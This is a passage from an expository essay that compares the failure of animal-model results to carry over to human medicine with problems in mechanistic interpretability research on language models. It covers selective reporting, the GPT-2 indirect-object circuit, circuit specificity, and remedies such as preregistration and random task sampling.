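Many frontier models are closed, which limits this access. Their developers withhold information about how they built and run them. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, argue that closed models are generally ill suited to scientific work. For outside researchers, a large model can therefore be harder to examine than a patient, who can at least consent to a biopsy. Trott concedes that most models come without repeated training runs or saved checkpoints, and that the available models don't represent the range of possible ones because they reflect commercial and research interests.

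Other differences make findings about networks harder to generalize than findings in medicine. Human biology has hardly changed since the first drug trials, so a result in patients stays relevant for decades, but developers replace frontier models within months. In a 2020 essay that Trott quotes, Chris Olah and colleagues, pioneers of circuit research, argued that if different networks mostly did not learn the same things, researchers would have to study a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year", which has not happened. Frontier models also go through long further training that most small research networks never had. A mechanism that this training creates or alters has no counterpart in a network that has only learned to predict text. It is also unclear which population a finding about networks applies to. A drug trial samples people, a fairly well-defined population,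 but Trott asks what a representative sample of language models would look like and finds no clear principles for deciding.

Size ratios are easy to calculate, but ratios between animals can't be compared directly with ratios between networks, because there is no way to convert grams into parameters. A laboratory mouse weighs about 20 grams and a person about 70 kilograms, a ratio of 3,500. GPT-2 small has roughly 120 million parameters. Chinchilla, a model that Google's laboratory DeepMind described in 2022 and that is no longer a frontier model, has 70 billion, nearly 600 times as many. On these figures the networks are closer in size than the animals, but the result depends heavily on which small network is chosen. Chinchilla has 14 million times as many parameters as a toy model with 5,000, about the same as the ratio of a person's weight to that of a five-milligram insect.

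A size ratio also doesn't show how much the mechanisms differ. Rats and mice are much closer in size than mice and people, yet some chemicals cause cancer in one species but not the other. The better reason for optimism about networks is that researchers can study a series of intermediate sizes and see where a mechanism changes.

On balance, premise 3 holds. It holds least firmly when comparing two models of different sizes from the same suite, and most firmly when comparing a toy model with a frontier model, where nearly all the known causes of failure are present.

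The conclusion follows if researchers can test the large network and testing is less of a burden than being wrong. In medicine, testing on people is often unsafe and expensive, which is why researchers use animals. With an open network, testing usually just takes work. The small network is still useful because it helps researchers find out what to test. Once they had learned from the two-layer network what an induction head does, they could score every head in a larger model for the same behaviour, which is much easier than discovering it among thousands of heads without knowing what to look for. Automated methods may eventually find circuits directly in each new model, making small networks unnecessary even for this. Trott thinks researchers would still want a theory of which findings carry over, because it would explain what makes two models alike.

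### The dispute over toy problems

Researchers who present results on toy problems are often asked for proof that the results apply to large language models. Defenders of the work reply that hardly any science began with its most complicated object. Gregor Mendel studied peas because their traits were easy to count and cross, and toy problems play the role in machine learning that peas and mice play in biology. In a small network trained on a known function, researchers can trace the whole computation and check whether their explanation is right. They can then ask which principles also hold in larger models.

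The defenders' favourite example is the work of Judah Folkman, whose laboratory found two proteins that shrank tumours in mice by cutting off their blood supply. Folkman told reporters, in effect, that the result was good news for mice with cancer. Blocking the growth of blood vessels later became a standard approach in cancer treatment, but neither protein won approval in the United States. The first successful drug of this kind there, bevacizumab, was an antibody. The example therefore supports a narrower claim than the defenders intend, because the hypothesis carried over from mice but the particular treatments did not. Something similar happened when Mendel moved from peas to hawkweeds. The ratios he had found in peas did not appear, because hawkweeds mostly set seed without fertilisation.

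Toy language models are a more specific case. They have only one to four layers but learn from ordinary text, as large models do. They may contain basic circuits that also occur in larger models, as induction heads do. Studying them may also help researchers learn how to analyze a network and which tools to trust. Supporters are less sure of this second benefit, because some techniques that work well on toy models work less well on large ones. They consider the value of toy models an open scientific question and would count a negative answer as progress.

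Critics are harsher. They argue that nobody needs deep learning for a task if a person can write a short program for it, and that explaining how a network does such a task has little practical value. They also complain that researchers pick convenient examples and put enormous human effort into each. Their most serious objection is that toy problems give little practice at the hard part of interpretability, which is coming up with a hypothesis about what a network is doing. On a toy problem, the researcher already knows roughly what the answer must look like. This objection would count against toy problems even as a source of ideas, the use that LaFollette and Shanks still allow for animal models.

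The objection is too strong, because researchers can know what task a network performs without knowing how it performs it. The small transformer that adds numbers like hours on a clock had a task anyone could program in one line. According to Sharkey and colleagues, it used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. But one surprise does not show that skill at explaining arithmetic carries over to explaining deception or long-range planning, and on that point the critics have the stronger argument.

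Sharkey and colleagues, whose review combines the views of researchers from many institutions, take a middle position. Well-studied networks let researchers check new results against old ones and build shared tools, so attractive but wrong explanations are less likely to survive. But they worry that a field devoted to such networks could end up making true statements about network structure that have no immediate practical use. They have the same worry about work on large models that covers only a few selected subtasks, so using a bigger network does not by itself solve the problem. They want researchers to pursue scientific study and engineering goals in parallel.

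Nanda describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* how one mechanistic interpretability team gave up on fully reverse-engineering networks. The team now works on today's models and judges its methods by proxy tasks, which stand in for a real safety problem and have checkable results.

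## Weak experiments and selective reporting

A drug can fail in patients even if mice and people respond to it identically, because the animal experiment may have given a false or exaggerated result. Dirnagl, Bannach‐Brown and McCann (2021), in *External validity in translational biomedicine*, ask why a result should hold in people when it often fails to hold in a similar experiment in another laboratory. They argue that a result's external validity is irrelevant if it lacks internal validity.

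### Randomisation, blinding and sample size

An experimenter needs two groups of animals that differ only in the treatment. Even when the rats are inbred and nearly identical, the experimenter should assign them to groups by chance, because most of the variation comes from inducing the disease, as van der Worp, Howells and colleagues (2010) point out in *Can Animal Models of Disease Reliably Inform Human Studies?* Stroke researchers block an artery in the rat's brain, and the block works better in some rats than in others. Someone who has seen which rats are doing badly could put more of them in the untreated group without meaning to. Randomisation should therefore come after the injury, and it should use dice or a random number generator, because a person picking animals "at random" from a cage can still choose which ones to take.

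Blinding means that the people who treat the animals, score them and decide which to exclude don't know which group each animal is in. Exclusions can distort a result as much as biased scoring can. Suppose a new drug for bowel cancer makes the tumours grow faster, and the animals with the largest tumours become weak and die of chest infections. If the experimenter leaves out every animal that died of an infection, the treated group loses its worst results and the drug looks harmless.

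An experiment also needs enough animals. Its power is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and researchers are supposed to calculate beforehand how many animals they need.

Few animal studies report any of these precautions. Of 183 papers on treatments in animal models of multiple sclerosis, 4 reported randomisation, 20 reported blinded scoring and none reported a sample size calculation. Of 118 such papers on Parkinson's disease, 14 reported randomisation, 18 blinded scoring and none a sample size calculation. Some researchers may have taken precautions they didn't mention. Others, according to van der Worp and colleagues, may have picked animals from a cage and called it randomisation.

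How much this distorts results is less certain. *Prof Benchie and Dr Athena* describes a 2003 analysis of 290 emergency medicine conference abstracts on animal and cell-line research. The odds of a significant finding were 3.4 times as high without randomisation and 3.2 times as high without blinding. Studies with neither had 5.2 times the odds of studies with both. But when researchers pooled 13 meta-analyses of stroke experiments, covering 15,635 animals, they found no significant effect of randomisation or blinded scoring. Only concealing the next assignment from the person allocating the animals made a detectable difference.

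### Published ALS drugs tested again

Repeating an experiment properly is the most direct way to find out whether a published effect is real. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. The standard mouse for testing ALS drugs carries 23 copies of a mutated human gene and dies at about 134 days. By 2008, at least 50 papers had described treatments that made these mice live longer. Only one of those treatments, riluzole, had helped patients, and it extended their lives by perhaps two months.

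Scott, Kranz and colleagues (2008) tested more than 70 drugs in 18,000 of these mice and found no effect from any of them, as they report in *Design, power, and interpretation of studies in the standard murine model*. To see where the published effects might have come from, they drew small groups at random from the lifespans of more than 2,000 untreated mice and labelled one group "treated". With four mice in each group, the average lifespans differed by more than 5% in 58% of these simulated studies.

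Much of this noise had identifiable sources. One mouse in ten died of something other than ALS, such as an infection. A few had lost copies of the mutated gene and lived for 195 days on average. Littermates tended to die at similar ages, so a group with several siblings could look unusually long-lived. When Scott and colleagues removed the unrelated deaths and the mice with missing copies, the share of spurious effects fell to 36%. It fell to 30% when they also split littermates between the groups. With 24 mice in each group, spurious effects almost disappeared.

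Of 81 published effects, 69 were no larger than this noise could produce. That count assumes the original laboratories excluded no animals. If they had all excluded the unrelated deaths and the mice with missing copies, 45 effects would still be within the noise.

Scott and colleagues then retested eight of the published drugs with larger, matched groups. These are six of them:

| Drug | Mice per group, published | Longer life, published | Mice per group, retest | Change in lifespan, retest |
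|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHI-P131 | 24–28 | 49% | 40 | +1.9% |
| Celecoxib | 27–28 | 25% | 90 | +0.5% |
| Creatine | 12 | 20% | 40 | +0.7% |
| Minocycline | 7 | 16% | 48 | −0.6% |
| Thalidomide | 10–12 | 16% | 24 | −1.9% |
| Ceftriaxone | 20 | 11% | 63 | +1.0% |

None of the eight drugs had a significant effect, although the retests had more than a 90% chance of detecting effects as large as the published ones. Celecoxib, creatine and minocycline had also failed in patients. Those failures are not evidence that mice and people differ, because a careful experiment in mice would have given the same result as the trials.

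Riluzole complicates this conclusion, because it didn't lengthen the lives of the mice either. Scott and colleagues suggest that its effect may be too small to detect without far more animals. They also consider the possibility that 23 copies of the gene cause a disease so aggressive that hardly any drug could slow it. If so, good drugs would fail in these mice along with bad ones, and the match between the mouse results and the failed trials would be weak evidence that the mice predict how drugs work in patients.

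Agreement between mouse and human results can also be misleading. One group reported that lithium slowed ALS in both the standard mouse and patients. Gill, Kidd and colleagues (2009), in *No Benefit from Chronic Lithium Dosing*, repeated the mouse experiment with 27 or 28 animals per group, matched siblings and blinded investigators, and found no benefit. Larger trials in patients found none either. The first two results agreed because both were wrong, but a concordance measure based on published results would have counted them as a success.

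### Why most positive results can be false

Careful experiments can still produce false results. Suppose researchers test 100 candidate drugs, 10 of which work. Their experiments are small and have a power of 20%, meaning that a drug that works has a 20% chance of testing positive. A drug that doesn't work has a 5% chance of testing positive.

- Of the 10 drugs that work, 10 × 0.20 = 2 test positive and 8 go unnoticed.
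- Of the 90 that don't, 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 test positive anyway.

So 2 of 6.5 positive results are true, or 31%. In general,

share of positives that are true = (p × power) ÷ (p × power + (1 − p) × α)

where p is the share of candidates that work and α is the false-positive rate. Larger experiments with a power of 80% would find 8 of the effective drugs, and the share would rise to 64%.

If journals publish only the positive results, a reader sees six or seven promising drugs and none of the 93 or so failures. A reader who also saw the failures might notice that 100 useless drugs would produce five positive results by chance, so six or seven are hardly impressive.

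Repetition makes this worse if researchers still publish only positive results. If five laboratories each test all 100 drugs, a useless drug has a 23% chance of at least one positive result (1 − 0.95⁵), and an effective one has a 67% chance. About 27 drugs will have published evidence in their favor, but only 7 of them work. For 22 of the 27, four of the five laboratories found no effect and didn't publish that result.

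Small experiments also exaggerate real effects. With seven mice in a group, a modest benefit reaches significance only when chance makes it look large, so the published figure is usually too high.

### Estimating what went unpublished

Nobody can count the experiments that researchers never published, but the published results can show signs that some are missing. *Publication Bias in Reports of Animal Stroke Studies* (Sena, van der Worp and colleagues, 2010) used a database of 1,359 experiments on 16 stroke treatments in nearly 20,000 animals. Only ten publications, about 2%, reported no significant effect on the size of the infarct, the area of brain tissue killed by the stroke.

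The results of imprecise experiments vary widely, so some should overestimate a treatment's effect and about as many should underestimate it. If the low estimates are mostly missing, researchers probably did not publish them. Trim-and-fill estimates how many more experiments would restore the balance and recalculates the average with them included. Sena and colleagues used it to estimate that 214 experiments were missing. Adding them reduced the average benefit from a 31.3% smaller infarct to a 23.8% smaller one, so the published figure was too high by nearly a third. The correction was much larger for oestrogens, from 26.7% to 11.9%, and negligible for melatonin.

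Lopsided results can have other causes. For instance, the worst experiments may also be the least precise, but Sena and colleagues checked for that and found no such link. They describe their figures as approximate, and more likely too low than too high.

Publication bias of this size can't by itself explain why so many stroke treatments that worked in animals failed in patients. Van der Worp and colleagues report that about 500 treatments had protected the brain in animal models, but only aspirin and very early treatment with the clot-dissolving drug alteplase had worked in patients. A treatment that really shrank infarcts by 23.8% would still be worth having. Either the published experiments are themselves biased, which trim-and-fill does not correct, or the animals also differ from the patients, or the trials from the experiments, in some way that affects the result.

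Tsilidis, Panagiotou and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of Excess Significance Bias in Animal Studies of Neurological Diseases*, looked for both kinds of bias with a different test. They calculated the power of each of 4,445 comparisons from 160 meta-analyses, with a median of 16 animals per comparison. An experiment with 20% power should yield a positive result one time in five, so adding up the powers gives the expected number of positive results. That number depends on the assumed size of the true effects. The literature contained 1,719 positive results, compared with 919 expected when they took the most precise experiment on each treatment as the best guide, and 1,450 expected when they used the pooled average, which any bias would already have inflated.

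The excess of significant results was about as large in experiments that reported randomisation as in those that didn't, which suggests that selective reporting caused much of it. Researchers may leave out whole experiments, or measure several outcomes and report only the one that worked. Only eight of the 160 treatments had a significant benefit, data from more than 500 animals and no signs of bias. One of the eight, melatonin for stroke, later had no significant effect in an animal experiment designed to avoid the usual biases.

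### A showcase circuit

Researchers who study neural networks can avoid many of these problems. They can easily run a network on thousands of prompts, which avoids small samples, and use an exact copy as a perfect control, which avoids unequal groups. But they still choose which behaviours to study and which results to publish, so selection can still bias the published evidence.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model, which is also the standard example used to showcase circuit research. The circuit is in GPT-2 small and supplies the missing name in prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. The circuit consists of 26 of the network's 144 attention heads, grouped into seven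 classes, three of which perform the main steps of the task.

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where.
2. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) read this record and steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the name that remains, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

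Previous-token heads and induction heads provide a second way to detect the repeated name. Surprisingly, the induction heads here pass on the position of "John" instead of predicting the word that followed it. Negative name-mover heads push against the correct answer, possibly to make the network less confident when it is wrong. Backup name-mover heads normally do something else, but they copy the name if the researcher disables the regular name movers. Disabling all the regular ones weakened the network's preference for "Mary" by only 5%.

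Wang and colleagues measured that preference using logits, the scores that a network gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. The correct name's logit exceeded the other name's by 3.56 on average. They then disabled each head outside the circuit by replacing its output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. They left the MLPs untouched throughout. The difference was still 87% of its original size. They call this property faithfulness.

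A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism. If a network has two copies of the same circuit, either of which is enough, a researcher who finds one copy will see it perform perfectly. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness. Let M be the whole network, C the circuit, K any set of heads in the circuit, and F the average logit difference. The circuit is complete if

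|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small for every choice of K. In other words, damage to the circuit should have the same effect whether or not the rest of the network is there to help.

The 26 heads have about 67 million possible subsets, so the researchers tested only a sample. When they removed heads at random, or a whole class at a time, the circuit and the full network still performed similarly. But when they searched for the subsets whose removal would make the two differ most, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes and made no obvious sense. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads scored even better on faithfulness, but random removals were enough to show that it was incomplete. A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found the whole mechanism.

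The circuit did better at predicting mistakes. The circuit relies on detecting a repeated name, so mentioning Mary a second time should cause errors. With an extra sentence about Mary, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

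Wang and colleagues chose the task because it was linguistically meaningful and because a person could write down a simple algorithm for it. Others have since chosen it partly because it had been used before. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reuses it because success is easy to score and results can be compared with earlier work. Language models can now describe the circuit too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a description by OpenAI's GPT-5 that lists the main classes of heads and refers to the published work, though it credits the work to Anthropic when most of the team were at Redwood Research. If developers test an automated interpretability system on this circuit, a good score may only show that the system has memorized the paper.

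### Circuits for six tasks compared

Wang and colleagues asked whether their circuit was enough for the task and whether each part contributed. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, add two requirements. A circuit should be consistent, meaning the network uses mostly the same parts from one example of a task to the next. It should also be specific, meaning that disabling it harms performance on its own task more than disabling another task's circuit does.

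Li and Subramani tested five open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a question about colours mentioned in the prompt, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they automatically scored every component and kept the top 10%. They used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which both estimate the effect of replacing a component's activation with the one from a slightly altered prompt. The components that recurred in at least half of the examples formed the task's circuit. They did this first with whole components (attention heads and MLPs) and then with single neurons inside the MLPs.

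| Circuit made of | Scoring method | Share of an example's circuit that recurs across the task | Extra accuracy lost by disabling the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Whole components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The last column compares the damage from disabling the task's own circuit with the average damage from disabling the other five. Circuits of whole components were consistent across examples but hardly specific to their task. Disabling a model's circuit for science questions, for instance, hurt its addition about as much as disabling its addition circuit. Circuits of neurons were specific, but few of the neurons recurred from one example to the next. In one of the models, circuits built from learned features behaved much like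 the neuron circuits.

Specificity seems to be low because the circuits share the same MLPs. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. Removing a rat's liver would stop it from running a maze, but that wouldn't show that the liver stores the route. Li and Subramani checked that most of the circuits mattered more to their tasks than random components of the same kinds, but this check can't distinguish components that do a particular task from components that every task needs.

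The circuits also depended on the scoring method. On a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical circuits), the two methods' circuits for the same task scored 0.23, while circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks scored 0.56. A finding that depends so heavily on the method has an internal validity problem, whether or not it carries over to larger networks.

None of this refutes the circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues traced individual heads at particular positions in the sentence and tested what each one did, which is far more precise than keeping the top 10% of components. They also left out the MLPs, which account for most of the overlap. But the results weaken the inference, which researchers have often made, that a network solves two tasks with the same algorithm if the tasks share components. The shared components may simply be ones that every task needs.

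### Selecting tasks with clean circuits

In the drug example, selective publication filled the literature with false results. Selecting tasks that have clean circuits instead makes such circuits seem more common than they are, even if each published circuit is real. Suppose 10 of a network's 100 behaviours have circuits that a person can understand. If researchers pick tasks that look promising and drop the projects that turn out messy, nearly every published circuit will be clean, just as nearly every stroke paper reported a benefit.

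Some of this selection happens before any experiment, when researchers look for a task with a simple algorithm. This needn't involve concealment, and Wang and colleagues stated their reason openly. But because of this choice, we can infer little from their success about tasks nobody can write an algorithm for. Other selection happens afterwards, when a team abandons a task without writing it up, which more closely resembles the unpublished stroke experiments. Its extent is harder to estimate, because trim-and-fill needs many measurements of the same quantity and the published circuits describe different tasks by different standards.

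The simplest correction is to report the number of attempts as well as the successes. Scott and colleagues did so when they reported that none of the 70 or so drugs they tested had worked. Anthropic did so in 2025 for its attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another as a model answers a single prompt. Its researchers found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Readers can therefore treat the detailed examples as coming from that quarter. The figure is rough, because the researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as satisfying.

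### What one successful case can prove

A defender of showcase circuits can reply that they are existence proofs, which need only one case. Wang and colleagues make a related argument by comparing their work to research on model organisms in biology, where studying one species closely leads to discoveries about others.

The reply is correct for some claims. The circuit in GPT-2 small, even with its gaps, is a strong counterexample to the claim that no behaviour a language model learns from ordinary text has a mechanism people can follow. It also proves that a network can contain backup heads that take over when others fail. Anyone who disables a component and sees no effect therefore has to consider that another component may have taken over.

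One circuit can't show that most behaviours have circuits like it, or that the same methods will work on a behaviour chosen because it is dangerous. Alteplase shows that a drug can work in both animals and stroke patients, but hundreds of other drugs shrank infarcts in rats and did not help people, so its success is no reason to expect the next one to work. Research on circuits has no comparable count of failures, so a reader can't tell whether the circuit in GPT-2 small is typical or a rare success.

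### Remedies in the two fields

Animal researchers have tried reporting rules first. The ARRIVE guidelines list what a paper should disclose, including how the researchers allocated animals and chose the sample size. Ferreira, Veening-Griffioen and colleagues write in *Levelling the Translational Gap for Animal to Human Efficacy Data* (2020) that laboratories have been remarkably slow to adopt such guidelines. *The Potential of Biomaterial-Based Approaches as Therapies for Ischemic Stroke*, a review of studies mostly published after ARRIVE, found that reporting was still poor.

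Full compliance would not solve the problem of missing results, because a paper can describe its randomisation perfectly and still report the one lucky experiment out of five. Preregistration is better suited to this, because researchers record the experiment and its main outcome before they begin, so others can see if the result never appears. Tsilidis and colleagues recommend it, and Sena and colleagues propose a central register based on the permits that most countries already require for animal experiments. Preregistration is also needed for evidence used outside journals. Before a first trial in people, ethics committees receive a brochure with the animal evidence. Ferreira and colleagues cite an analysis of 109 such brochures in which only 6% of the animal studies of effectiveness reported no significant effect.

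Preregistration would be easier to evade in circuits research than in animal research. A mouse study takes months and needs a permit, but a researcher can try a dozen tasks on an open model in a week and register only the one that worked. Sampling tasks at random would be more effective. A team could draw random prompts from ordinary text, decide in advance what counts as an explanation, and publish the share of prompts it could explain.

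Random sampling is hard to combine with many methods for finding circuits, because they compare each prompt with a slightly altered one that has a different answer. Such pairs are easy to make for sentences about Mary and John, but not for an arbitrary paragraph. Most tokens in ordinary text are also of little interest, and the behaviours that worry safety researchers are rare in it. To study those behaviours, a team would have to list them first and then sample from the list.

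Publishing failed searches for circuits would also help, provided that researchers report how much effort they put in. A search may fail because the network has no clean circuit for the task, or because the researchers stopped too soon.

Retesting a finding is much easier with networks than with animals. Scott and colleagues needed hundreds of mice to check eight drugs, whereas anyone can download GPT-2 small and repeat Wang and colleagues' experiments on the same network.

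## Disease induced in laboratory animals and disease that arises naturally

A careful experiment can still mislead if the animals do not have the same disease as the patients. In an induced model, the experimenter produces the disease, or at least its symptoms, by surgery, a toxin, an added gene or an infection. The symptoms may resemble those in people even though their causes are quite different.

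Parkinson's disease slowly destroys the brain cells that make dopamine, a chemical that people need to control their movements. According to van der Worp and colleagues, researchers have mostly used animals in which they damaged these cells all at once, and they gave protective drugs before or at the same time as the injury. A drug can succeed in such an animal by blocking the injury, which doesn't help a patient who was never injured that way. *Is it possible to overcome issues of external validity* (Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga, 2018) points out the same problem in multiple sclerosis research. Experimenters usually give the drug some days before the animal shows any impairment, so the drug may only block the induction of the disease. Doctors can't treat people that early because they don't know who will develop multiple sclerosis.

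Adding a gene to an animal can reproduce a natural cause of disease, but only for the patients who have that cause. The gene that causes ALS in the standard mouse is mutated in only about 3% of patients. Several drugs that seemed to help these mice were antibiotics or general anti-inflammatories, which may have treated the animals' infections rather than their ALS.

### Stroke in rats and in patients

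Stroke researchers typically block an artery in the brain of a young, healthy rat or mouse and give the drug soon afterwards. The typical patient is elderly, has other illnesses and reaches a hospital hours after the stroke began. Van der Worp and colleagues collected figures on these differences:

| | Animal studies | Patients and clinical trials |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Almost always young | Mostly elderly |
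| High blood pressure | About 10% of studies used such animals | Up to 75% of patients |
| Diabetes or high blood sugar | Under 1% of studies used diabetic animals | Up to 68% of patients have high blood sugar |
| Start of treatment | 10 minutes after the stroke (median for five drugs) | Usually hours after the stroke |
| Main measure of success | Size of the infarct | How well the patient functions |
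| Time of measurement | 1 to 3 days | 3 months |

Tirilazad is a typical example of a stroke drug that worked in animals but failed in patients. *Quest for Quality in Translational Stroke Research* recounts that it shrank infarcts by an average of 29% in 18 studies with 544 animals. Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga note that it worked in animals that received it within 10 minutes of a stroke. Doctors then gave either tirilazad or a placebo to 556 patients within six hours of their strokes, and the drug did not help. A later review of all the trials found that it made patients worse.

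### NXY-059

In 1999 the Stroke Therapy Academic Industry Roundtable (STAIR) published standards for the animal evidence behind a stroke drug. The drug should work in at least two laboratories, in both sexes, in primates as well as rodents, and after both temporary and permanent blockages. The animals' behaviour should improve for at least a month, and the experiments should be randomised and blinded.

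AstraZeneca's NXY-059, which neutralises reactive molecules called free radicals, seemed to meet these standards and even protected the brains of marmosets. It slightly reduced disability in the first large trial, SAINT I, which had 1,722 patients. Shuaib, Lees and colleagues (2007), in *NXY-059 for the treatment of acute ischemic stroke*, tried to confirm this in a second trial, SAINT II, with 3,306 patients, but disability after 90 days was no different from that with placebo. When Diener, Lees and colleagues (2008) pooled the two trials in *NXY-059 for the treatment of acute stroke*, the odds of a better outcome with the drug were 1.02 times those with placebo (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.13).

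*Evidence for the Efficacy of NXY-059 in Experimental Focal Cerebral Ischaemia* (Macleod, van der Worp and colleagues, 2008) reviewed the animal studies. Nine publications, covering 408 animals, reported on infarct size, with an average reduction of 43.3%. The reduction was 20.3% in studies that reported randomisation and 52.8% in the others. The studies met the STAIR standards only when taken together, with one using primates and another using randomisation. Only one publication met all the standards for experimental quality.

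Besides weak experiments, another problem was that only 7% of the animals tested with NXY-059 had high blood pressure, compared with 77% of the patients in SAINT II. The drug shrank infarcts by 17.6% in rats with high blood pressure and by 47.8% in healthy animals. With only nine publications, it is impossible to separate the effect of the animals' health from that of randomisation, because the laboratories that randomised may also have been the ones that used unhealthy rats. But evidence from other drugs suggests that the animals' health matters. In *Empirical Evidence of Bias in the Design of Experimental Stroke Studies* (2008), Crossley, Sena and colleagues analysed 13 stroke meta-analyses and found no significant effect of randomisation, but did find that studies in healthy animals overestimated the benefit.

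The patients also received the drug later than the animals did. The median delay in the animal studies was 145 minutes, and the average in SAINT II was 228 minutes. Bath, Gray and colleagues, in *Effects of NXY-059 in experimental stroke*, combined data on 585 animals and found a benefit when treatment began up to 180 minutes after the blockage. By that limit, the average patient was treated too late. Minnerup, Sutherland and colleagues (2012), in *Neuroprotection for Stroke*, put the limit in animals at four hours. The average patient would then have been treated just in time, but many others would have been treated too late, since the trials accepted people up to six hours after their stroke. They add that the trials included strokes in parts of the brain where the animal experiments had not tested the drug.

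The stroke drug NXY-059 failed in patients, but this is poor evidence that rats and people respond differently to the same stroke, because nobody compared the two species with similar strokes, similar health and similar delays before treatment.

### Origin, body and timing

A rat with an induced stroke differs from a human patient in how the disease began, what the rest of the body is like, and when treatment starts. Each difference threatens a different kind of validity and needs a different remedy, but critics often call a model "artificial" without saying what is wrong with it.

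How a disease arises affects a model's construct validity. In rat models of stroke, a surgeon blocks an artery, whereas a patient's stroke often follows years of damage to the blood vessels. If a drug acts on a process that occurs only in surgically induced strokes, testing it in older rats or giving it later won't make the result apply to patients.

The state of the body affects external validity even when the disease is the same. A blocked artery might kill brain cells in the same way in a young rat and an old one, but high blood pressure or other medicines could still change what a drug does. Researchers can test this by using old animals with other illnesses. Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga warn that using such animals raises an ethical problem, because they suffer for longer.

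Differences in treatment timing mainly threaten predictive validity. If a rat recovers when treated after 10 minutes, a patient treated after 10 minutes might recover too. To fix the mismatch, experimenters can treat the animals later, or doctors can limit a trial to patients who arrive early.

The ENACT trial shows that these differences matter even within one species. Repairing a weak spot in a brain artery sometimes causes small strokes, so doctors know in advance when a patient is at risk. The trial tested a drug called NA-1 in such patients and found signs of fewer or smaller areas of damage on brain scans. But *Brain cytoprotection in acute ischemic stroke in the reperfusion era* (Gao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that large trials of drugs that act on the same kind of injury have been negative overall in ordinary stroke patients. Both groups were human, so a difference between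 species can't explain the different results. They could be due to the size and origin of the strokes, the timing, or the larger trials measuring disability instead of damage on a scan.

### The TGN1412 trial

Some failures are unrelated to the use of artificially induced disease. TGN1412 was a CD28 superagonist, an antibody that strongly activates T cells through a receptor called CD28. T cells are white blood cells that direct much of the immune response. In conventional laboratory mice, a drug of this type had multiplied regulatory T cells, which restrain inflammation, and had relieved several autoimmune and inflammatory diseases. Monkeys had tolerated TGN1412 itself.

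In 2006 six healthy volunteers received a drug at a dose 500 times smaller than the one that had been safe in animals. All six soon became critically ill. The drug had activated inflammatory T cells, and their bodies released large amounts of cytokines, the proteins that immune cells use as signals. Several of the volunteers' organs failed.

The volunteers had no disease, so neither the origin of a disease nor the timing of treatment could account for the result. The remaining explanations were differences between species and differences in how the animals and the volunteers had lived. Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga treat the case as a clear example of a species difference, since the developers had chosen to test the drug in monkeys for their close relation to humans.

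### Laboratory mice with wild mothers

Most laboratory mice live in very clean conditions that exclude many of the microbes a wild mouse would meet. Drude, Nagel-Riedasch and colleagues (2024) explain in *A facility for laboratory mice with a natural microbiome at Charité* that the immune systems of these mice resemble those of newborn babies more than those of adults. The microbes strongly affect some diseases. *New insights into the microbiota of wild mice* describes an experiment in which influenza killed 83% of ordinary laboratory mice but only 8% of those with gut microbes from wild mice.

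Rosshart, Herz and colleagues (2019), in *Laboratory mice born to wild mice have natural microbiota*, set out to give laboratory mice a natural set of microbes while keeping their well-known genes. They transferred embryos of the standard inbred strain, C57BL/6, into wild females. The pups, which they called wildlings, picked up bacteria, fungi and viruses from their mothers. Their descendants kept these microbes for generations, even after antibiotics or a change of diet, and the immune cells in their blood and spleens closely resembled those of wild mice.

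Rosshart and colleagues then gave wildlings two kinds of treatment that had worked in rodents but failed in people. One was a CD28 superagonist. The other blocked tumour necrosis factor (TNF), a cytokine that promotes inflammation, during septic shock. The experimenters induced the lethal shock with endotoxin, a bacterial poison, rather than studying mice with a natural infection.

| Treatment | Conventional laboratory mice | Wildlings | People |
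|---|---|---|---|
| CD28 superagonist | Regulatory T cells multiplied | Inflammatory cytokines rose and regulatory T cells did not multiply | Life-threatening inflammation |
| Blocking TNF in septic shock | The treatment saved them | The treatment did not save them | The treatment failed |

In the septic shock experiment, both groups of mice had genes from the same strain, the same induced illness and the same treatment. Their survival differed because of their microbes and the effects those microbes had already had on their bodies. The experiment reproduced the treatment's failure in humans without needing a more natural disease.

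Wildlings are expensive to create and need separate housing, because their microbes would spread to other mice. In *Laboratory mice engrafted with natural gut microbiota possess a wildling-like phenotype*, Runge, von Zedtwitz and colleagues (2025) describe a much easier method. They fed a single dose of gut contents from wildlings to one of five laboratory mice in a cage, and within 28 days all five had gut microbes like those of wildlings. The method worked with mice from five major suppliers. Feeding laboratory microbes to wildlings had no effect.

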